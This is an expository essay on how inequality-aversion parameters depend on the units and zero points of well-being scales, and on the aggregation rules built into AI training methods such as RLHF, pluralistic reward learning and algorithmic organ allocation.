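In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, traces a long line of "ordinalist" economists back to this critique. They accept that people can rank options for themselves, but not that anyone can compare satisfaction between people.

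People's choices reveal how they rank their options and little else. Suppose a town can build a library or a pool, and Ruth prefers the library while Sam prefers the pool. If an economist scores the library 2 and the pool 1 for Ruth, and the library 1 and the pool 3 for Sam, the pool wins by 4 to 3. Scores of 20 for the library and 10 for the pool describe Ruth's preference equally well, but with them the library wins by 21 to 13. The economist can't determine which scores to use from any choice Ruth or Sam might make.

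We can learn a bit more from gambles. If Ruth is indifferent between the pool and an even chance of the library or nothing, then the pool's value to her is halfway between the library's and that of nothing. Cooper and colleagues used gambles this way to measure the relative size of steps in life satisfaction. But the economist can still multiply all of Ruth's scores by ten, or add 50 to them, without contradicting any of her choices, so her scores have no unit or zero in common with Sam's.

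In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a ranking for society. The rule had to respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and give nobody the power to dictate the result. Arrow proved that no such rule exists. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, describes the most influential explanation, which the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1970. Sen argued that Arrow's rule had too little information, because rankings don't show how much anyone gains or who is worse off.

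Sen let the rule use numerical scores, provided that it gives the same verdict for any two sets of scores that contain the same information. This condition is needed because the number assigned to a person's well-being depends on the scale used, just as the same person's mass is 70 in kilograms and 70,000 in grams.

The total-only rule has this problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a plain or priority-weighted sum of well-being is well defined only if gains can be compared between people. Nebel (2023) explains in *The Sum of Well-Being* that knowing who is better off than whom is not enough for a sum. It is enough for the worst-off-only rule.

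### What each function needs

One way to see what a function needs is to change the scores and check whether its ranking of the options changes.

| Function | Changes that leave its ranking the same | What people's scores must share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same number, or adding a different constant to each person's | A unit for gains |
| Kolm-Pollak | Adding the same constant to everyone's scores, or multiplying them all by the same number and dividing κ by it | A unit and comparable levels |
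| Atkinson | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same number | A unit, comparable levels and a meaningful zero |

Adding 3 to Sam's score under every option adds 3 to every total, so a plain sum ranks the options as before. In the Kolm-Pollak function, the same change divides Sam's weight by exp(3κ) and leaves Ruth's unchanged, which can change the ranking. Adding 3 to both people's scores under every option can change the Atkinson ranking but not the other two.

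Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*, identified which functions are admissible under two assumptions about scores. On a *ratio scale*, multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing of substance, and on a *translation scale*, the same is true of adding the same number to every score. Among functions that add up individual scores and favour the worse-off, only the Atkinson family is admissible on a ratio scale, provided all scores are positive, and only the Kolm-Pollak family is admissible on a translation scale. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, rely on results of this kind to determine which power mean an AI planner may maximise, given how comparable people's utilities are.

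The legal scholar Matthew Adler prefers the Atkinson family for this reason. He argues that if welfare has no natural unit, changing the unit must never change the ranking, and the Kolm-Pollak function appears to fail that test. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, replies that this argument confuses changing the unit with changing people's well-being. Converting "utils" into "shmutils" leaves everyone's life the same, whereas doubling everyone's well-being widens the gap between them, which a judge may care about. Nebel compares κ to a tree's yearly growth rate, which can be restated in months without assuming that the year is a natural unit of time.

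The reply succeeds as a point about units, but it commits a Kolm-Pollak judge to a constant that nobody has independent reason to believe in, as Nebel accepts. The judge also has to get the constant's size from somewhere, such as a survey.

### Moving the zero

The median weights in Layard and Oparina's survey were 100 at level 2 and 49 at level 9. The table applies the weight formulas to these two answers, changing only the labels on the scale, to show how much the position of the zero matters.

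| Labels on the scale | The two levels | ε | κ per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 2 and 9 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 1 to 11 | 3 and 10 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| −1 to 9 (zero moved up one point) | 1 and 8 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 20 and 90 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The respondent's opinion is the same in every row. An analyst who applied the 0.59 from the second row to the usual 0 to 10 scale would give the person at 2 a weight of 2.4 relative to the person at 9, instead of 2.0. Applying the 0.34 would give a weight of 1.7.

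Mixing up units does far more damage to κ. A κ of 0.10 applied to a scale from 0 to 100 gives the worse-off person more than 1,000 times the weight of the better-off one. But an error of that size is hard to miss, and dividing κ by ten corrects it exactly. A misplaced zero can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows which row has the zero in the right place. On the survey scale, 0 means "not at all satisfied", which is the end of the scale but not necessarily an absence of well-being. If the true zero were at 2, no ε could reproduce the respondent's answers, since any positive ε gives someone at zero an infinite weight.

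Philosophers usually set zero wellbeing at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Nebel objects that some lives may be worse than neutral, and the Atkinson function does not work for them. When ε is 0.5, the function requires the square root of a negative number. When ε is 3, its value rises as a person below zero becomes worse off.

For any terrible life one can imagine a worse one, so negative numbers can't be avoided by placing the zero at the worst possible life. Placing it at the lowest level that anyone reaches in the available options does avoid them, but then adding an option that nobody would want can change which of the others is best. Suppose two people are equally badly off, and a policymaker with an ε of 0.5 can give each of them 1 unit or give one of them 3. The lowest level is their current one, so the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3). The square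 roots add up to 2 and 1.73, so the policymaker should give each person 1 unit. Now add a third option that makes both people 100 units worse off. The zero drops to that level, and the first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sums are now 20.10 and 20.15, so the policymaker should give one person 3 units instead.

For some quantities, the zero comes from the way people measure them. When two rods are laid end to end, their lengths add, and zero is the length that adds nothing. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* studies what would follow if welfare could be measured this way. Whether it can be is a separate question, and the life-satisfaction surveys don't measure it this way.

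### Incomes, healthy years and self-reports

The simplest basis for comparison is something observable. Incomes and healthy years have a common unit, comparable levels and an obvious zero, so both ε and κ are well defined for them. But the same amount can benefit one person more than another. If Sam needs €300 a month for a wheelchair and a carer, and Ruth needs neither, equal incomes leave Sam worse off. An analyst can subtract the €300 from Sam's income, but there is no similar amount to subtract for pain, loneliness or the loss of a job.

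Life-satisfaction reports cover all of these, but their scale is less certain, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. Layard and Oparina admit that comparability is "surely not perfect", but argue that without a good deal of it, reports would not correlate with people's circumstances and behaviour as they do. These correlations are fair evidence that higher scores generally go with better lives, but weaker evidence of a common unit, because they could still appear if some people spread their answers over twice as much of the scale as others.

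*The comparability of subjective scales*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, identifies four assumptions that must hold before people's reports can be compared as quantities, and argues that researchers can test these assumptions. It also suggests that people may use a scale in the same way because they want to be understood, which gives them a reason to read the scale as they expect others to. This plausibly explains why the numbers carry meaning, but a shared convention about the scale does not guarantee that a 10 is equally good for everyone.

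Researchers can check more directly whether people use a rating scale the same way by asking them to rate the same described lives. If Ruth gives the middle one of Cooper and colleagues' five imaginary people a 5 and Sam gives the same person a 7, a researcher can treat the gap as a difference in how they use the scale, and adjust Ruth's and Sam's ratings of their own lives to correct for it.

The adjustment assumes that Ruth and Sam agree about how good the described life is, but they may not. About 5 percent of participants rated some of the lives in an unexpected order, and in the pilot some people explained that a perfect life would lack challenge. Cooper and colleagues discarded such answers as misunderstandings of life satisfaction, but the answers could also reflect a different view of what makes a life go well. Participants were told to judge each life by the priorities of the person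 living it, which should reduce the problem.

Layard and Oparina told respondents to rely on their own understanding of each level instead of describing a life at that level, so the weights of 100 and 49 may refer to somewhat different lives for different respondents.

### Being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people by asking which of them one would rather be. An *extended preference* ranks combinations of a person and a situation, such as being Ruth with her tastes and income, or being Sam with his. A single set of extended preferences, including preferences between gambles, puts everyone's well-being levels and gains on one scale.

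The difficulty is whose extended preferences to use. Even after fully imagining both lives, one person might prefer to be a contented monk and another an anxious but brilliant surgeon. Harsanyi thought that anyone who really took on others' tastes would rank the lives the same way. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, note that critics have heavily disputed this assumption.

Adler's theory, which Voorhoeve reviews in *Matthew D. Adler*, accommodates the disagreement by representing well-being with a set of utility functions instead of one. The monk is better off than the surgeon if all the functions place the monk higher, but the question stays open if they rank the two differently.

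Even a rough comparison between people can settle some choices. Suppose we know only that a unit on Sam's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ruth's. A policy that gives Sam three units and takes one from Ruth still raises the total. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the choice to a fairly small set of options. But the same uncertainty could cancel an equity weight of 2. If Sam's unit is worth only half of Ruth's, doubling its weight just makes it count the same as hers.

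### Equivalent incomes

*Equivalent income* measures well-being in money while also accounting for the rest of life. It is the income that would leave a person as well off as now, by their own preferences, if everything else were at some reference level. Suppose Sam earns €2,000 a month and has chronic back pain, and would be just as satisfied with €1,500 and no pain. If the reference level is good health, his equivalent income is €1,500. Ruth is healthy and earns €1,700, so she counts as better off although she earns less.

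Who is worse off can depend on the reference level. Suppose Ruth minds pain less than Sam does, and would need only €1,900 with back pain to be as satisfied as she is now. If back pain is the reference, Sam's equivalent income is the €2,000 he earns and Ruth's is €1,900, so she is now worse off than Sam, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Good health is a more natural reference than back pain, but for family life, working hours or where to live there may be no natural choice.

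Many people also can't name an exact amount. If Sam can only say that his figure is between €1,300 and €1,800, it could be above or below Ruth's €1,700, so an analyst has to decide how to treat the range.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

Other methods use a statistical rule to make people's scales equal. The best known sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, so the range has the same value for everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that defenders of this rule present it as a matter of fairness, not as a claim that everybody enjoys their best option equally. Critics object that if the only options are winning or losing a dollar, the rule treats the dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one.

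Adding a new best or worst option can also change the ranking of the others. And when utilities come from choices between gambles, the rule oddly counts cautious people as better off than others with the same money. For example, if incomes can range from nothing to €10,000, a risk-neutral person with €2,500 is a quarter of the way up the scale. A more cautious person with the same amount, whose utility is proportional to the square root of income, is halfway up.

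Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the problem to challenge the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whatever they feel about it. On that theory, feelings can't provide a common unit for comparing people's welfare. This makes a rule that treats everyone's utility range as equal more tempting, but it also makes the rule's arbitrariness harder to accept.

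An equal-variance rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Cooper and colleagues used this rule to give their participants equal influence, with the current British distribution of life satisfaction as the reference. The rule is a sensible way to combine judges' opinions, but it doesn't show that a point of life satisfaction is worth the same to one recipient as to another. Applied to recipients, it would give someone whom a policy barely affects as much influence as someone whose life depends on it. The standard deviation also depends on the reference distribution, so new national statistics could change how one person's benefit is weighed against another's even if neither person's preferences have changed.

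In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest difference a person can notice as one unit of benefit. If Ruth notices twenty steps between two situations and Sam notices ten, the same improvement counts twice as much for Ruth. It's hard to see why sharper perception should give her a stronger claim to it.

### Utilities with a common unit

In 1957 the game theorists Luce and Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities lacks an "outside thing" that both could measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give a general account of what such a thing could be. They start with a *virtual commodity*, which is a rule for changing any situation by a given amount. Adding two units and then three must have the same effect as adding five. A virtual commodity is a unit for someone's utility u if, for every situation x and amount t,

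u(x with t units added) = u(x) + t

In this theory, utilities are comparable when they can all be measured in units of the same virtual commodity. The commodity can be a physical good that everyone values at a constant rate, or something more abstract, such as a fixed amount of probability moved from a lottery's worst prize to its best.

The definition rules out some utilities. Two people with identical preferences can't share a unit if one person's utility is a nonlinear function of the other's. There is also no common unit when no change would benefit everyone. For example, if three people divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, any change that benefits two of them harms the third.

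Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner has to add up the utilities if the planner respects unanimity, treats everyone alike, compares two options only by the utilities in those options and relies only on the comparisons that a common unit allows. The result strongly supports the plain sum and rules out ε and κ. A common unit lets the planner compare people's gains but not their levels of utility, so the planner can't tell who is worse off.

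The result leaves more room for inequality aversion than it seems to, because the planner must first choose a unit. Suppose Ruth and Sam have their original incomes of $36,000 and $4,000, and each cares only about their own income. If the unit is one more dollar for each of them, their utilities are their incomes, and the planner maximises total income. If the unit is the same percentage increase for each, their utilities are the logarithms of their incomes. Adding these up gives the same ranking as an Atkinson function with an ε of 1, in which a dollar for Sam counts nine times as much as a dollar for Ruth. If the unit adds three dollars to Ruth's income for every dollar it adds to Sam's, in proportion to the square roots of their incomes, ε is 0.5.

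In this simple case, choosing a suitable unit can produce any value of the inequality-aversion parameter ε. The choice of unit therefore has the same effect as setting ε, even though the planner only adds up benefits. Caradonna and Raines obtain much tighter limits for larger groups with varied preferences, but they agree that choosing among the remaining units requires further economic or moral considerations.

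Their analysis of gambles also shows that Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, the equal-range rule and Nash welfare are all plain sums in different units. For a sufficiently varied group, these and their mixtures are the only possibilities.

The theory also exposes a problem with adding up money measures of welfare. In one example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and different tastes for two goods, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. When Caradonna and Raines value each household's loss as an amount of money at fixed reference prices, the total loss is 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, which favors the second tax. But these money measures have no common unit. A proportional increase in everything a household consumes does work as a unit for all three households. In that unit, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, which favors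 the first tax. Part of the reason is that the richest household spends most on the first good, and a proportional unit gives its money less weight.

Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat gains as amounts of the same thing. This is a weaker claim than saying the gains really are equal, and the two don't claim that their utilities measure what people actually feel.

### A common level at the poverty line

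Fleurbaey and Zuber make levels of utility comparable between people, which a common unit alone does not do. They start from utilities based on choices between gambles and rescale them so that, at the poverty line, everyone has the same utility and gains the same amount from an extra euro.

Suppose the poverty line is €1,000 a month and two people differ only in how cautious they are. Their utility curves have the shape of the Atkinson function, with 0.5 in place of ε for the bolder person and 2 for the more cautious one. If an extra euro is worth 1 to each of them at the poverty line, then at €800 it is worth 1.12 to the bolder person and 1.56 to the cautious one, and at €2,000 it is worth 0.71 and 0.25. As long as everyone is averse to risk, a euro for anybody below the line is therefore worth more than a euro for anybody above it. The cautious person also has lower utility at both incomes,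 which fits the view that aversion to risk is a burden.

This avoids the odd results of the equal-range rule, but someone has to choose where the line goes. The method also assumes that two people at the line are equally well off, even if one of them needs the wheelchair. Fleurbaey and Zuber defend the rule by its consequences for fairness, rather than by claiming to have found that an extra euro at the line feels the same to everyone.

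A judge can give extra priority to the worse-off by applying the same curve to everyone's rescaled utility. The judge may then reject a gamble that everyone affected would accept. If the poverty line is set at zero, everyone below it has a negative utility, so the Kolm-Pollak function suits this scale better than the Atkinson function, which can't handle negative values. Setting the line at a higher number would leave fewer people with negative utilities, but the Atkinson function's ε would then depend on the number the analyst picked.

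### What an elicited parameter can be attached to

| Basis for comparison | Common unit | Comparable levels | Meaningful zero | Parameter it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income or healthy years | Yes | Yes | Yes | ε or κ |
| Life satisfaction with described lives | If people agree about the lives | If people agree about the lives | No | κ |
| Extended preferences | Yes, for one set of preferences | Yes, for one set of preferences | Only with a neutral life added | κ, or ε if all lives are above neutral |
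| Equivalent income | Yes, once the reference is fixed | Yes, once the reference is fixed | Yes | ε or κ |
| Equal range | By rule | By rule | By rule | ε or κ, but only for that set of options |
| Equal variance | By rule | No | No | Neither |
| Common unit | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Poverty-line scale | By rule | By rule | Only the poverty line | κ |

A parameter also has to be estimated from questions about the quantity it is applied to, so few of the combinations in the table have an actual estimate. The income surveys support an ε for income, and the health surveys support one for healthy years. Neither value can be used for equivalent incomes or the poverty-line scale, because respondents were not judging those quantities. The unit and zero of scores from the reward models used to train AI systems would need the same scrutiny.

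For well-being itself, the best candidate is a κ per point of life satisfaction, which doesn't require a zero point, with descriptions of lives to fix what the points mean. But the two British studies disagree about the size of this κ. Layard and Oparina's ratings give 0.10 per point, while the median ratio of 4 in Cooper and colleagues' gambles implies about 0.69, nearly seven times as high. If one group of respondents had spread the same lives over twice as many points as the other, that would explain only a twofold difference.

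## Welfare functions in the training of AI systems

Training an AI system requires a single objective, even when the system affects many people in different ways. Chatbot developers usually learn one reward from thousands of people's choices between responses. Other designers train one system to serve several groups, each with its own reward. Hospitals and charities may want a system that allocates something scarce, such as donor hearts or donated food. In each case the objective contains an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the benefits of different people and could include an inequality-aversion parameter. Designers who keep the groups' rewards separate have to write this formula down, but in chatbot training the statistical method usually determines it without anyone choosing it.

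### The rule inside pooled preferences

The standard method for chatbots is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a model learns a reward r for each response, and further training makes high-reward responses more likely. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that everybody's choices reflect the same rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

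The model predicts that people choose A over B 73 percent of the time if A's reward is 1 higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3 higher. It doesn't include who made each choice, so it treats disagreement between people the same way as hesitation by one person.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with enough randomly paired comparisons, the learned rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. In one of their examples, a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions could mention Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants raises the average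 benefit by 3.2 units, but 80 percent of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of failure minority erasure.

The Borda count can also go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red although three of the five people like blue best.

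No value of ε or κ reproduces the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses that the person likes less, then averages these shares across people. Each person's favourite response therefore gets a score close to 1 from that person and their least favourite a score close to 0, much as under the equal-range rule. When people's utilities have a typical, bell-shaped spread, this compresses differences both among very good outcomes and among very bad ones. An inequality-averse function compresses only the differences among good outcomes, so it gives a very bad outcome for one person far more weight than the Borda count does.

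*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of how much weight each person gets. Suppose 70 percent of users gain 1 unit from response A compared with B, and 30 percent lose 10. On average, A is worse by 2.3 units. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger group chooses A 73 percent of the time and the smaller group almost never does. A therefore wins 51 percent of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. The result would be the same if the smaller group lost 1,000 units. For a standard class of utilities, Aouad and colleagues prove that RLHF takes a weighted average that gives less weight to people who choose more consistently, so people with the strongest preferences have the least influence.

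One proposed method judges the reward model only by how many choices it predicts correctly. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the method recovers the ranking by average utility. In simulations with AI imitations of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It would still get the 70–30 example wrong, because the utilities there aren't symmetric and A wins most comparisons. Even when the method works, it ranks options by average utility, which corresponds to an ε of zero.

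Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from data that record only which response each person prefers, no matter how many comparisons there are. They also warn that giving strong preferences their full weight could lead a system to serve the people with the most extreme views. Their method estimates a range of rewards for each response, which is wide where people or instructions disagree. A cautious developer can rank responses by the bottom of this range, which is close to a rule that considers only the worst off. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 13 percent for the more successful of two cautious versions.

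Optimising the learned reward creates a further problem. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the system produces that response every time, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Under the paper's alternative, the chance of each response depends on the share of people who like it best. This helps when people can take turns getting what they want, but it ignores how much each side gains or loses.

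### Separate rewards and an explicit rule

To use an inequality-aversion parameter ε, a developer has to know whose preference each comparison records. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, keep this information and learn a separate reward for each person or group. In their example, half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model can't identify B as a compromise. With separate rewards, the three options still have equal totals, but B ranks first for any positive ε.

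Zhong and colleagues use the power-mean form of the Atkinson function, with an exponent of 1 − ε, and concentrate on ε = 0, ε = 1 and the worst-off-only rule. Learning many rewards separately would take a lot of data, so they assume that the parties differ along only a few shared dimensions. If there are M parties, each making n comparisons, and a reward depends on d features of a response but the parties differ along only r dimensions, the error in each party's reward is roughly proportional to

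√[ (r² + d·r²·ln d / M) / n ]

apart from a term for the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 features, 1,000 parties and 3 shared dimensions, the part in round brackets is about 71. It would be about 1,000 for a party whose reward the developer learned alone. Because some error remains, the algorithm scores each candidate policy (a rule for how the system acts) under the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data, and picks the policy with the best such score.

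Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine people's rewards with a different formula:

(1/α) · ln[ (1/N) · Σ exp(α·r) ]

This is the Kolm-Pollak equivalent with α = −κ. Park and colleagues justify it by axioms that include translation invariance. Both standard families therefore appear in the theory of AI training, but neither paper bases its parameter on people's judgments about inequality.

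High inequality aversion can also give people a reason to lie about their preferences. Park and colleagues consider people who divide 100 percent between two answers according to how much they like each. One dissenter prefers 60–40, and everyone else prefers 20–80. The version of their rule that considers only the worst-off takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33–67. If the dissenter instead reports about 87–13, the lowest figures are 20 and 13, and the result is the 60–40 split the dissenter wanted, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging people according to their effect on the result, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

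### Two policies and two groups

Suppose policy X gives two groups rewards of 9 and 1, and policy Y gives them 5 and 4. X has the higher total, 10 compared with 9, but Y is much better for the worse-off group. The Atkinson function ranks them equally when

9^(1−ε) + 1^(1−ε) = 5^(1−ε) + 4^(1−ε)

which holds at an ε of about 0.26. Below that, the system should adopt X, and above it Y. Now add 5 to every reward, so that X gives 14 and 6 and Y gives 10 and 9. Each group gains or loses exactly as much as before when the system switches policy, but the threshold is now about 0.61. A system with an ε of 0.5 would adopt Y with the original rewards and X with the new ones.

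The table shows what happens under this and other changes.

| Change to the rewards | Policy X | Policy Y | X is better if ε is below | X is better if κ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 1 | 5 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.064 |
| Add 5 to both groups | 14 and 6 | 10 and 9 | 0.61 | 0.064 |
| Double both groups | 18 and 2 | 10 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.032 |
| Add 5 to the second group only | 9 and 6 | 5 and 9 | X always better | X always better |
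| Triple the second group only | 9 and 3 | 5 and 12 | Y always better | Y always better |

The developer can't tell from comparisons whether to add 5, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive, as the Atkinson function requires, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. The Kolm-Pollak function avoids this problem as long as the constant is the same for everyone, but comparisons can't show whether it is. Adding 5 to only the second group's rewards changes no predicted choices, but it makes every judge prefer X, from one who counts only the total to one who counts only the worst-off.

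The formula sets the size of differences between rewards by how consistently people choose, so a group that answers carefully will appear to have more at stake than one that answers hurriedly. Tripling a group's rewards turns a 73 percent preference into a 95 percent one, and a developer can't tell from the choices alone whether the group cares more or made fewer mistakes.

A developer who knows which group made each choice can learn each group's reward. Combining the rewards also requires the common unit, comparable levels and meaningful zero discussed in the previous section, which the developer can't get by collecting more comparisons between responses.

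### Learning the parameter from a decision-maker

Pardeshi and colleagues propose a method for fitting a power mean to a decision-maker's judgments. It assumes that every option comes with a known, positive utility for each of d people, measured on a common scale. The decision-maker can either choose between pairs of options or score each option. As before, the exponent p is 1 − ε. The table shows how the number of judgments needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people.

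| Judgments | If people's weights are known | If the algorithm must learn the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | No growth with d | d log d |
| Choices between pairs | log d | d log d |
| Choices, a share ρ of them wrong at random | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Choices that are less reliable when the options are close | No growth with d | d log d |

The last row uses a different measure of accuracy, so it doesn't show that unreliable choices are easier to learn from than reliable ones. With known weights and error-free choices, going from a thousand people to a million only about doubles the number of choices needed, because the preference between two options can reverse only a limited number of times as p varies. Between policies X and Y it reverses once, at an ε of 0.26, so a choice between them rules out every value on one side of 0.26.

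If a fraction ρ of choices are wrong at random, the algorithm needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many choices. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10 percent are wrong, 4 times at 25 percent, and 25 times at 40 percent. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the options. If a decision-maker consistently misunderstands the question, the algorithm's result will be wrong however many choices it gets.

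Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued hundreds of possible recipients. The estimates used eight features, such as travel time and local poverty. But a computer simulation made the choices between options, using a fixed exponent and random errors. The algorithm predicted the choices and recovered the stakeholders' weights more accurately when it had more data and the choices contained fewer errors.

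The exponent was harder to recover from choices than from scores. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that when p is negative (ε above 1), changing p has little effect on the predictions. Surveys have the same difficulty with people who tolerate very large leaks. The guarantees in the table are about predicting judgments, so an algorithm can predict a decision-maker's judgments well on familiar options and still have the wrong ε for a choice with much higher stakes.

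### When the exponent is uncertain

Survey estimates of ε for income range from below 0.5 to above 3, so a designer may not want to commit to a single value. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small *portfolio* of policies instead. For every ε from zero to infinity, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach a chosen fraction q of the best attainable score. With policies X and Y and the original rewards, Y alone meets this requirement for q = 0.9. It is the best policy for every ε above 0.26, and even at ε = 0 its average of 4.5 is 90 percent of X's average of 5.

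A small portfolio suffices because the power mean never falls as ε gets smaller. A policy that is best at one ε keeps at least the same score at lower values. It stops being good enough only when the best attainable score has risen by a factor of 1/q, which can happen only so many times before the score reaches the highest possible reward. The number of policies needed therefore grows in proportion to

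ln(highest reward / lowest reward) / ln(1/q)

One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only a few mothers each week, and a policy decides which ones. A single policy reached 92 percent of the best score at every ε that Kim and colleagues checked, a set of two reached 98 percent, and a set of seven reached 100 percent after rounding. In a simulated disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy reached 71 percent and a set of two reached 90 percent.

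If one policy does nearly as well as any other at every plausible ε, eliciting a more precise value has little practical use. But these percentages depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 5 to every reward raises Y's worst result from 90 to 95 percent without changing anyone's situation. Policies with similar scores can also treat particular groups very differently. In the Indian example, the three policies in one portfolio favoured different age and education groups. Kim and colleagues present these differences as information for the staff who choose between the policies.

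The designer must also decide whether to apply the welfare function to each outcome or to long-run averages. Suppose a system flips a coin to decide which of two groups gets a reward of 9 and which gets 1. Each group averages 5, so a function applied to the averages gives 5. Applied to each outcome with an ε of 1, it gives 3, the geometric mean of 9 and 1. Kim and colleagues recommend judging each outcome when a single run matters most, and judging averages when rewards accumulate over many runs. A transplant is an example of the first case, because a patient who needs only one gains little from a fair average over many patients.

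A designer can also change the rule after training. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) leave a trained policy as it is and adjust its action probabilities using a second, smaller model that estimates the effect on welfare. Their welfare function weights groups by rank, like the Gini-based function. The method requires the system to observe each group's reward separately while it operates.

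Another approach limits harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's benefit against a system that chooses between the options at random, then maximises the total subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. As with protected income, a large gain elsewhere can't justify a loss beyond the limit, but here the designer sets the floor rather than deriving it from ε. Random choice also provides a natural zero, although the Atkinson function couldn't use it because people can fall below it. Adding up benefits across people still requires a common unit.

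### Donor hearts and divisible goods

Earlier methods for eliciting views on organ allocation often involved asking people which of two patients should have priority. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to compare the results of the whole system. In one comparison, option B gives 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than option A and leads to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities get a transplant. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

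The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered about 40 such questions each. An algorithm chose each question according to earlier answers and estimated how much weight the participant gave to six outcomes. The averages were:

| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 |
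| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Shorter transport distance | 0.04 |

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximise the weighted sum and tested it in a simulation based on American records from 2019. The policy reached 95 percent of the score of an ideal policy with full information about the future, compared with 66 percent for the current American rules. The transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8 to 66.2 percent. A simple policy that always picked the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 percent, so most of the improvement came from years gained, the outcome participants weighted most.

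This objective includes equity but has no inequality-aversion parameter. One more percentage point in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities adds the same amount whether the rate is 20 or 90 percent, even if it already exceeds everyone else's. Zilberstein and colleagues give two reasons for using fixed weights. They prove that optimising arbitrary utility functions can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The fixed weights also predicted 76 percent of participants' answers to ten further questions, and for the 13 people who explained their choices, language models that read the explanations predicted no better than the weights did. Neither reason rules out adding ε, which is only one parameter. Estimating it would require questions that vary how far disadvantaged patients are behind other patients.

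The study also combines participants' opinions, separately from patients' benefits. Each participant's weights add up to 1, and the objective uses the plain average, so every participant has equal influence. As with the equal-variance rule, equal influence among participants doesn't determine how much priority a worse-off patient should have.

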